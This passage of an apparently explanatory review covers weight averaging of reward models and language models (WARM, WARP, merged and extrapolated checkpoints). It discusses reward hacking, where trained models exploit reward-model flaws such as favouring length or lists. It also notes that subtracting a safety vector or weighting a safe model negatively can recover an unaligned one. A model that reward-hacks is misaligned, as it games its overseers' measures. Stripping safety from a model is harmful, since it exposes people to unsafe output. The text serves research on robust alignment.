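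The recipe resembles an ordinary model soup, because all the models learn the same task.

1. **Start from shared weights.** Each reward model begins as an instruction-tuned language model with a new final layer that outputs a score. This layer gets some training on its own first, while the rest of the network stays frozen.
2. **Train several copies.** The copies see the same preference data in different orders, with slightly different learning rates and other settings. They can also start from different points of the same instruction-tuning run.
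3. **Average their weights equally.** The result is one reward model, which costs no more to run than any of its ingredients.

Training the final layer first helps keep the copies connected. In the experiments by Juneja and colleagues, the text classifiers with barriers between them each had a different random output layer.

Ramé and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts. A large language model, PaLM-L, compared pairs of summaries in place of human annotators, and the researchers trained much smaller reward models on its choices. They tested these reward models on 92,000 new pairs written by other language models. Averaging the weights of two reward models raised accuracy by less than one percentage point, from about 76%, and gave nearly the same accuracy as an ensemble of the two.

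### Why averaging forgets wrong labels

Ramé and colleagues swapped a quarter of the training labels, so that the worse summary counted as the better one. This made the difference between averaging weights and averaging scores clearer. The weight-averaged model reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than the ensemble, which averages scores. It did slightly worse than the ensemble on the correctly labelled training pairs, but as well or better on new pairs from the same source. Its advantage was larger on summaries from other models, though at most about two percentage points.

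They explain the difference with a simplified two-layer network, in which the first layer detects features of a summary and the second turns them into a score. Each training run learns to use feature j with probability pⱼ. In an ensemble of many runs, the feature's effect on the score is proportional to pⱼ, the share of runs that use it. Averaging the weights scales the feature by pⱼ in each layer, so its effect is proportional to pⱼ².

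| Share of runs that learn the feature | Relative weight in an ensemble | Relative weight in the averaged model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A model usually fits a wrong label by memorising some incidental feature of that example, and different runs memorise different features. These are the features in the top row, and averaging the weights almost removes them.

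By the same calculation, the method stops working when all the runs learn the same shortcut, which averaging could make relatively more important. If every run learns that longer summaries score higher, length is in the bottom row and keeps its full weight. If the middle row is a real sign of quality that only 60% of runs learn, and the two features are otherwise equally strong, length counts 1.7 times as much as quality in the ensemble and 2.8 times as much in the averaged model. Ramé and colleagues accept that if each reward model relies mainly on length, the average probably will too.

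### Less hacking, according to an AI judge

To test whether averaging reward models improves a language model's output, Ramé and colleagues first tried best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N summaries and the reward model picks one. They used N = 8 for one language model and N = 1,000 for another. A larger reward model then scored the chosen summaries. Those picked by an average of two reward models scored higher than those picked by a two-model ensemble or by either of the two best single reward models, and averaging six models did better still. In comparisons judged by PaLM-L, the averaged model's choices beat randomly selected summaries up to 92.5% of the time.

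In the reinforcement learning experiments, the control's scores rose at first and later collapsed, the usual sign of reward hacking. Averaging more reward models delayed the collapse, and it also raised the peak score for up to six models. Going from six to ten delayed the collapse further but did not raise the peak, perhaps because the last four models were individually less accurate. A language model trained for 3,500 steps with six averaged reward models won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained for 3,000 steps with the best single reward model.

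The 79.4% figure needs two qualifications. First, PaLM-L judged the comparisons, with no human judges, and it had also produced the training labels. This is a sensible way to detect hacking, because the reward models' target is known exactly, but responses that matched flaws in PaLM-L's preferences would count as successes. Second, the figure compares an average of six reward models with a single one. Ramé and colleagues ran ensembles of only two models to save compute, so the fair comparison is between an average of two and an ensemble of two. Averaging still did better, and the ensemble collapsed earlier.

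WARM is good evidence that averaging reward models reduces exploitation of their random errors, but not that a rewarded soup does the same, because WARM trains only one language model on the averaged reward. The two methods are more similar under DPO, which needs no separate reward model. Ramé and colleagues note that averaging DPO's implicit reward models amounts to averaging the language models, but they leave this extension for future work. They also suggest averaging reward models from different groups of annotators in unequal shares to train personalised language models.

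### More reward for the same KL divergence

*WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) returned to averaging the weights of language models. A KL penalty limits reward hacking, but it also limits how much the model can improve. To get more reward at any given KL divergence, WARP averages weights at three stages of training.

1. **A moving anchor.** The KL penalty normally compares the model with its fixed starting point. WARP compares it with a running average of its own weights, which moves 1% of the way towards the current weights at every step. The penalty is therefore strict at first and loosens as training continues.
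2. **A merge of separate runs.** Two or more copies train on the same reward with the prompts in different orders, and WARP combines their weight changes.
3. **A step back towards the start.** If θ₀ is the starting model and θ_m the merged one, the result is (1 − η)θ₀ + ηθ_m, with η between 0 and 1. Sliding η traces a front between low KL and high reward.

The procedure can then repeat, usually from the model at η = 0.3.

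For the merge, Ramé and colleagues replace the ordinary average with spherical interpolation. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the two runs' changes from the starting weights and Ω is the angle between them, the merged change is

(sin((1 − λ)Ω) / sin Ω) · δ₁ + (sin(λΩ) / sin Ω) · δ₂.

In the experiments, Ω was close to 90 degrees, so with λ = 0.5 each change is multiplied by about 0.71, instead of 0.5 as in an ordinary average. If the changes are equally long, the merged model is as far from the starting model as each of the two fine-tuned models. This is the same as taking the ordinary average and moving it 41% farther from the starting model, which resembles the final step of Bone Soups. Spherical merging consistently gave a higher reward than ordinary averaging, at a slightly higher KL divergence.

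The tests used Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. Without a penalty, the reward rose very fast, but the run reached the researchers' limit on KL divergence after about 1,000 of its 9,000 planned steps, and they attribute most of the rise to reward hacking. The moving anchor gave a better front than fixed anchors did. Merging two runs and then moving the merged weights part of the way back toward the starting model gave a front above every point the runs reached during training, and merging up to five runs improved it further.

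Near the starting model, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance, so moving the merged model halfway back toward the starting model removes about three quarters of the divergence. If the reward is quadratic and peaks at the merged model, the same step loses only a quarter of the gain in reward.

### Is more reward at low KL really less hacking?

These fronts are measured with the training reward, so they don't show whether the answers improved or the models exploited the reward more efficiently. Ramé and colleagues used the largest reward model available, so they had no larger one to use as an independent control like the one in the WARM experiments. The two runs in each merge also train on the same reward model. If that reward model scores long answers too highly, both runs will learn to write long answers, and the merged model will still write them.

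*Sail into the Headwind* (2024) reports that methods such as DPO, which learn from a fixed set of comparisons, can lead to reward hacking even when the model's KL divergence from its starting point is low. The fixed data may contain so few examples of some kinds of answer that a small change in the model leads it to produce answers on which the learned preferences are wrong. WARP generates new answers during training, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but it is a reason not to treat KL divergence as a measure of reward hacking.

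Ramé and colleagues concede that their reward model is accurate only at low KL, so they also compared answers from different models side by side. A slight preference counts as 0.5, a normal one as 1 and a strong one as 1.5. A positive average in the table means that the model in that row was preferred to the model in that column. Mistral 7B and Mixtral are open models from the company Mistral.

| Model | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
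|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B 1.1 (Google's release) | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| One run with the moving anchor | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, first round | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, third round | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, fifth round | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The single run with the moving anchor only matched Google's own release, so the improvement came with the merging and the later rounds. All the gains are small compared with a slight preference, and they stopped after the third round. WARP's three rounds of two runs also add up to 46,000 training steps, about five times the standard 9,000 for a single run. The table has no baseline that uses the same amount of training in another way, such as trying several single runs and keeping the best.

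### Recovering abilities that training damaged

Training on a reward can also harm skills that the reward doesn't cover, such as mathematics or coding. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax. The reward omits a criterion that the starting model already meets, so moving back towards the starting weights can restore some of the lost skill. Lin and colleagues did this in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) by averaging the tuned and untuned weights. WARP's third stage does the same, which Ramé and colleagues describe as recovering features from pretraining.

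In the example with two rewards that favor long answers, averaging the best soup with the starting model helps, but only partly. Suppose the starting model is at (0, 1), so its answers have the right length but too little caution. It scores −4 on the user's reward, as does the best soup, at (2, 3). The point halfway between them, (1, 2), scores −2. Averaging reduces the excess length that both experts share, because the starting model doesn't have it, but it also removes half of the useful change in caution. No point on the line through the two models reaches the ideal (2, 1).

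WARP's benchmark results are consistent with this account. The model from the third round scored 66.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while Google's Gemma 7B 1.1 scored 55.6%. On MBPP, a coding test, it scored 45.4% against 39.0%, and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, 57.6% against 56.4%. Optimizing for reward with WARP evidently didn't harm these abilities. However, the two models differ in their whole reinforcement learning procedure, so the results don't isolate the effect of averaging.

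### Errors that all the models share

Averaging reduces exploitation only if the models make different mistakes, and models that start from the same weights tend to make similar ones. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the problem comes from shared pretraining.

The experiments used five T5 language models at each of three sizes, pretrained from scratch and differing only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of training text. Each model was then fine-tuned five times into a reward model for each of three tasks: Reddit summaries, helpful dialogue and factually consistent news summaries. This gave 25 reward models per size and task. On ordinary test data, the 25 were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points.

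Optimising against one reward model revealed how it differed from the others. When a reward model picked the best of several answers, the other reward models scored that answer lower than it did. Models with the same pretraining as the first gave it much higher scores than models with different pretraining, and this gap didn't disappear in larger models. Two reward models with different pretraining picked different best answers from 16 candidates more than half the time, for both summaries and dialogues. Agreement fell further when a language model was trained on one of the rewards.

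Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five reward models and combined their scores. With the largest models on Reddit summaries, the best-of-n summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the starting model's summaries 85.3% of the time. The rate rose to 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared one pretraining run, and to 90% with an ensemble whose members came from five different pretraining runs. In reinforcement learning, reward hacking was most common with single reward models, less common with shared-pretraining ensembles, and least common with ensembles from different pretraining runs.

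This seriously limits weight averaging, which depends on shared pretraining. A developer who wants the more diverse reward models has to run them as an ensemble. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge this advantage of ensembles and add that an ensemble can also lower the reward when its members give different scores. Weight averaging does not allow this, because the averaged model gives only one score.

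Even ensembles of reward models with different pretraining did not prevent all reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five behaviors that language models learned both from single reward models and from these ensembles.

| Task | Habits after reinforcement learning with an ensemble |
|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | about half of the answers became lists, against roughly 8% in the preference data |
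| Reddit summaries | length doubled, and so did the longest stretch copied from the post |
| News summaries, trained for factual consistency | summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers |

Annotators of the summary data preferred slightly longer summaries. Every reward model learned this preference and extended it to lengths far outside the data, where no examples contradicted it. Pretraining the five models separately didn't prevent this, because the preference data were the same. The result agrees with the calculation for WARM, in which a feature that every run learns keeps its full weight.

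The judges in such experiments can share the errors too. Eisenstein and colleagues found more hacking when the judge was a prompted language model that had not been trained on the preference data than when it was a larger reward model trained on them. A soup that appears safe when scored by a related reward model may therefore do worse under a more independent judge. In its review of earlier work, *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) similarly concludes that ensembles and averaged reward models improve robustness when the data change but leave exploitable blind spots.

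One advantage of rewarded soups over WARM is that they average only the language models, so the reward models can have different architectures, pretraining and preference data. A developer could train several experts for the same criterion, each on an unrelated reward model, and average them. Each expert would pick up some quirks of its own reward model, and averaging might dilute them, as it diluted a single expert's length error in the example. Rame and colleagues came close to this when they averaged four assistant experts trained on four different reward models, but they scored the result with those same four rewards. Testing whether the soup hacks less than its experts would require an independent judge, and the comparison should include single experts moved back to the same KL divergence as the soup.

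## Evidence from released models

Most of the experiments so far used models that researchers had trained for the purpose. Companies also publish models, sometimes at several stages of training, and anyone can download two of these checkpoints and average their weights. The checkpoints are rarely experts trained on separate rewards, so outsiders usually mix a tuned model with an earlier stage of itself. This is still relevant to rewarded soups because the mix keeps only part of the change made by tuning, just as an even average of two experts keeps only half of each expert's change to the starting model.

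### Averaging a pretrained model with its tuned version

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, 2025) averaged the weights of the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma-3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, and later of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They call a model "instruction-tuned" if it has had any training after pretraining that is meant to align it. The tuned model's share of the average is λ, which runs from 0 (the pretrained model) to 1 (the tuned model).

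Their main concern was calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts the answers into groups by confidence, measures the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and n is the total. Tuning made the ECE much worse in every model. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning with up to ten options per question, the tuned Gemma-3 12B was right 39.8% of the time and had an ECE of 0.533. If it was overconfident in every group, its average confidence was about 93%.

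Hu and colleagues also used BBH (23 difficult reasoning tasks), GPQA (graduate-level science questions), the hardest problems in the MATH competition set, and IFEval, which checks whether answers follow explicit instructions such as a minimum word count. The table shows results for Gemma-3 12B, with every column except ECE in percentages.

| λ | MMLU-Pro | ECE on MMLU-Pro | BBH | MATH | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
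| 0 (pretrained) | 42.4 | 0.024 | 54.3 | 16.3 | 19.4 |
| 0.3 | 44.1 | 0.173 | 60.1 | 32.4 | 35.5 |
| 0.5 | 44.1 | 0.265 | 61.7 | 43.0 | 47.5 |
| 0.7 | 43.2 | 0.352 | 62.6 | 48.5 | 55.5 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.430 | 62.5 | 55.1 | 76.2 |
| 1 (tuned) | 39.8 | 0.533 | 63.3 | 55.8 | 77.1 |

At λ = 0.5, the averaged model is more accurate on MMLU-Pro than either parent and has half the tuned model's ECE. Hu and colleagues report that the best averages of the 12B and 27B models beat the tuned models on this test by more than four percentage points. Part of that gain is recovered accuracy that tuning had lost, and the averages beat the more accurate pretrained models by 1.9 and 2.5 points. Hu and colleagues chose the best λ on the test questions themselves, but this matters little because λ = 0.5 does almost as well.

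Averaging reduced the tuned model's ECE roughly in proportion to the pretrained model's share, 1 − λ. The midpoint between the two models' ECEs is 0.279, close to the 0.265 measured for their equal average. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant, can also reduce overconfidence, although it needs labelled data for each task. It cannot change which answer the model ranks first, so the gain in accuracy is better evidence for averaging than the drop in ECE.

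Hu and colleagues call the averages Pareto-superior, which is true only for some pairs of measures. The equal-weight average beats the tuned 12B model on MMLU-Pro accuracy and calibration but scores 13 points lower on MATH and 30 points lower on IFEval. No average of the 12B models beat the tuned model on BBH.

### Large losses from a small step back

If benchmark scores are treated as rewards, the first hypothesis also fails for the averages on some benchmarks. The table below compares the averages' scores at λ = 0.9 with the chord, calculated from the two parents' scores.

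| Model | IFEval, tuned | IFEval, λ = 0.9 | IFEval, chord | MATH, tuned | MATH, λ = 0.9 | MATH, chord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | 70.4 | 60.8 | 65.5 | 38.1 | 37.2 | 35.0 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 77.1 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.8 | 55.1 | 51.9 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 80.6 | 77.6 | 74.6 | 63.1 | 63.1 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 41.2 | 26.6 | 39.4 | 21.8 | 10.3 | 20.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 58.0 | 48.2 | 54.3 | 37.5 | 25.3 | 35.4 |
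| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.4 | 56.8 | 67.2 | 49.0 | 35.8 | 46.4 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 73.0 | 39.2 | 66.5 | 19.9 | 15.3 | 18.5 |

The two larger Gemma models stay above the chord on both tests, while Llama and all the Qwen models fall below it on both. Llama loses almost half its IFEval score when only a tenth of the average comes from the pretrained model. Its ECE on BBH also falls, from 0.198 to 0.074, so most of the calibration difference between the two Llama checkpoints appears in the last tenth of the line.

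The scores may partly reflect how the models were tested. Tuned models expect prompts in a chat format, so if the tuned model and the averages were prompted in different formats, the scores could change suddenly at the end of the line. The scores may also depend on the averaging method. The results above come from spherical interpolation, and Hu and colleagues repeated the experiments on Gemma and Qwen with ordinary linear averages. For Gemma-3 12B, the two methods' MMLU-Pro scores never differed by more than 0.2 points. For Qwen2.5 7B, IFEval at λ = 0.8 was 58.0% with the spherical method and 36.4% with the linear one, although at λ = 0.9 the two agreed almost exactly.

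Geometry is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Spherical merging has a clear effect in WARP because it combines weight changes that are nearly at right angles, but Hu and colleagues apply it to the complete weights. Fine-tuning usually changes these only slightly, so the models' weights point in almost the same direction and the two formulas give almost the same model. Either IFEval is very sensitive to tiny differences in these models' weights or the testing was inconsistent in some way.

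### Safe behaviour is easy to average away

On the benchmarks above, moving Gemma-3 12B from λ = 1 to λ = 0.9 lowers its scores on IFEval, MATH and BBH by less than one point each, raises its MMLU-Pro score by 1.6 points and reduces overconfidence. This tradeoff looks favorable, but Hu and colleagues also tested two of the models on ToxiGen, a dataset of hateful and harmless statements about groups of people, on which higher scores are safer.

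| λ | Gemma-3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained) | 43.2 | 60.3 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.5 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.3 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.1 |
| 1 (tuned) | 86.4 | 82.8 |

The pretrained model is in effect an unsafe component of the average, and giving it a 10% share removed about two thirds of Gemma's gain on this safety measure and all of Qwen's. A developer who chose λ from accuracy and calibration alone would not have noticed the loss.

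In Hu and colleagues' experiments, all nine Qwen averages of a pretrained and a tuned model scored below the pretrained model on ToxiGen, by 1.0 to 2.5 points. These results don't quite support their argument that such an average is inherently at least as safe as the pretrained model, which is already public. The differences are small and may be noise, but averaging doesn't guarantee that the result will be as safe as the less safe parent. On WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, the averages stayed within about four points of both parents.

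ToxiGen was created to detect hate speech, so its scores may reflect how well a model recognises toxic statements rather than how often it writes them. Neither test measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests, which is what most concerns developers when they add a harmlessness reward. The sharp drop is a reason to test refusals at every λ offered, but it doesn't show that refusals disappear equally fast.

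The same problem arises when someone fine-tunes a safe public model for a specialised task. *SafeMERGE* notes that fine-tuning can weaken safety even when the training data are harmless. It merges the fine-tuned model with a safety-aligned one, but only in the layers where the fine-tuned model departs from safe behaviour, as measured by cosine similarity (how closely two directions agree). The other layers keep their specialised weights. This relaxes the main restriction in the quadratic analysis, where a soup has to use one λ for every weight.

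*Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) presents MergeAlign, a method that adds safety to a domain expert by combining its vector with that of a general instruction-tuned model. A model's vector is the difference between its weights and those of its base model. In two domains, the merged models were about as safe as the instruction-tuned model on general safety benchmarks and lost little of the expert's specialised performance. The method is close to a rewarded soup for expertise and safety, although the models it combines were not trained on separate rewards.

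The operation also works in reverse. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that subtracting the safety vector from a safe model can recover an unaligned one. Shi and colleagues produced a similar effect by giving a safe expert a negative weight.

### Moving past the tuned model

If a tuned model lies on a line that leads from its starting model towards better answers, moving further along the line may improve it. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, tested this with public models. They used an instruction-tuned model with weights θ₀ and the version tuned further on human preferences, θ₁, and calculated

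θ₂ = θ₁ + α(θ₁ − θ₀).

With α = 0.3, for instance, the new model is 30% farther from the starting model than θ₁ is. Creating the new model takes no training. Zheng and colleagues tried five values of α from 0.1 to 0.5 and picked the best using a reward model that had not been used to train any of the language models.

AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a GPT-4 judge to compare a model's answers with those of a GPT-4 baseline. Extrapolation raised the win rate of all twelve models tested, which had 1.8 to 70 billion weights, by an average of 4.4 percentage points. The judge tends to favour long answers, and correcting for length reduced the average gain to 2.1 points. The largest corrected gain was 4.5 points, for the 70-billion-weight Tulu 2.

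The gains suggest that these models had stopped short of the best point on the line from the starting model through their own weights. Zheng and colleagues think this is partly because the KL penalty holds training back. The quadratic analysis assumes that each expert has reached its maximum. If real experts have not, averaging shrinks changes that were already too small, so a soup may need to be moved further from the starting model, as in the final step of Bone Soups.

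In a controlled experiment, Zheng and colleagues trained one starting model with DPO on different amounts of the same preference data. The starting model's win rate, corrected for length, was 8.7%.

| Share of the data | After DPO | After extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| 10% | 10.4% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 12.9% | 21.3% |
| 40% | 14.6% | 16.6% |
| 100% | 17.3% | 20.2% |

The model trained on a fifth of the data and then extrapolated beat the fully trained one, even when that one was extrapolated too. But the gain does not rise steadily with the amount of data. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the model trained on 40% of the data had learned to use length as a shortcut, because even a small α made its answers much longer. More passes through the data or a higher learning rate caused similar problems. Extrapolation amplifies whatever the model learned in training, including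 mistakes.

Whether extrapolation helps also depends on which training stage separates the two models. Zheng and colleagues extrapolated from a pretrained Mistral model through its instruction-tuned version, and the answers got worse. Their explanation is that instruction tuning, unlike the later preference training, does not directly optimise for what people prefer. Hu and colleagues saw the same decline with Gemma-3 12B. The tuned model scored 77.1% on IFEval, and extrapolation lowered this to 75.4% at λ = 1.1, 58.8% at 1.5 and 10.3% at 2, where the model also got almost no MATH answers right.

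Zheng and colleagues found that extrapolating from one finished model to another did not help when they tried it with two versions of OpenChat and two of Gemma 7B. The second model in each pair was not trained from the first, so the line between them did not follow a direction of steady improvement. In Bone Soups, the line between the models corresponds to a change in preferences, but two public models rarely have such a clear relationship.

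### Averaging in developers' own models

Some developers average weights to build the models they release. Cohere's technical report, *Command A* (2025), lists a merging-based approach among the model's key innovations and says it combines expert-level performance in different capabilities in a single model. The report emphasises multilingual work, instruction following and agentic tasks, in which the model carries out a series of actions. The finished model runs on two A100 or H100 GPUs, so any benefit from combining experts does not require running them all.

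Command A is evidence that a company found merging practical for a commercial model. Its final scores are much weaker evidence that merging beats training on everything together, because Cohere also changed the architecture, data and training algorithms. Isolating the effect of merging would require a comparison with a model trained jointly on the same data with the same computing budget. Merging experts in different tasks is also an easier test than merging models trained on conflicting rewards, since one model can often be good at both coding and translation.

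Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) cites both WARM, which averages reward models, and WARP, which averages language models trained on the same reward. Its authors include Ramé, Ferret and Vieillard, who helped develop those methods. Google probably used some form of averaging in Gemma 3, but the citations alone do not show what it averaged or how much the model improved as a result. If Google used WARP, the tuned checkpoints that Hu and colleagues averaged with pretrained ones were already averages.

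Command A, WARM and WARP all use averaging to build one fixed model. The developer chooses each model's share of the average, tests the result and gives every user the same weights. A rewarded soup is meant to leave the choice of shares open. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* describes users customising a merged model to their own values, and its example is Personalized Soups, a research method, not a commercial product.

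A fixed model is easier to check before release. The ToxiGen results suggest that safety can change abruptly with λ, so a developer who lets users adjust λ would have to test many settings. Users of open models can already average the weights themselves, and Hu and colleagues did the merging without a GPU. But users' options depend on which checkpoints developers publish. Zheng and colleagues could not test Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma or Qwen in 2024 because the developers had released the final models without the instruction-tuned checkpoints from which preference training began. A user who wants to balance helpfulness against harmlessness needs a separate expert for each, trained from the same starting model.
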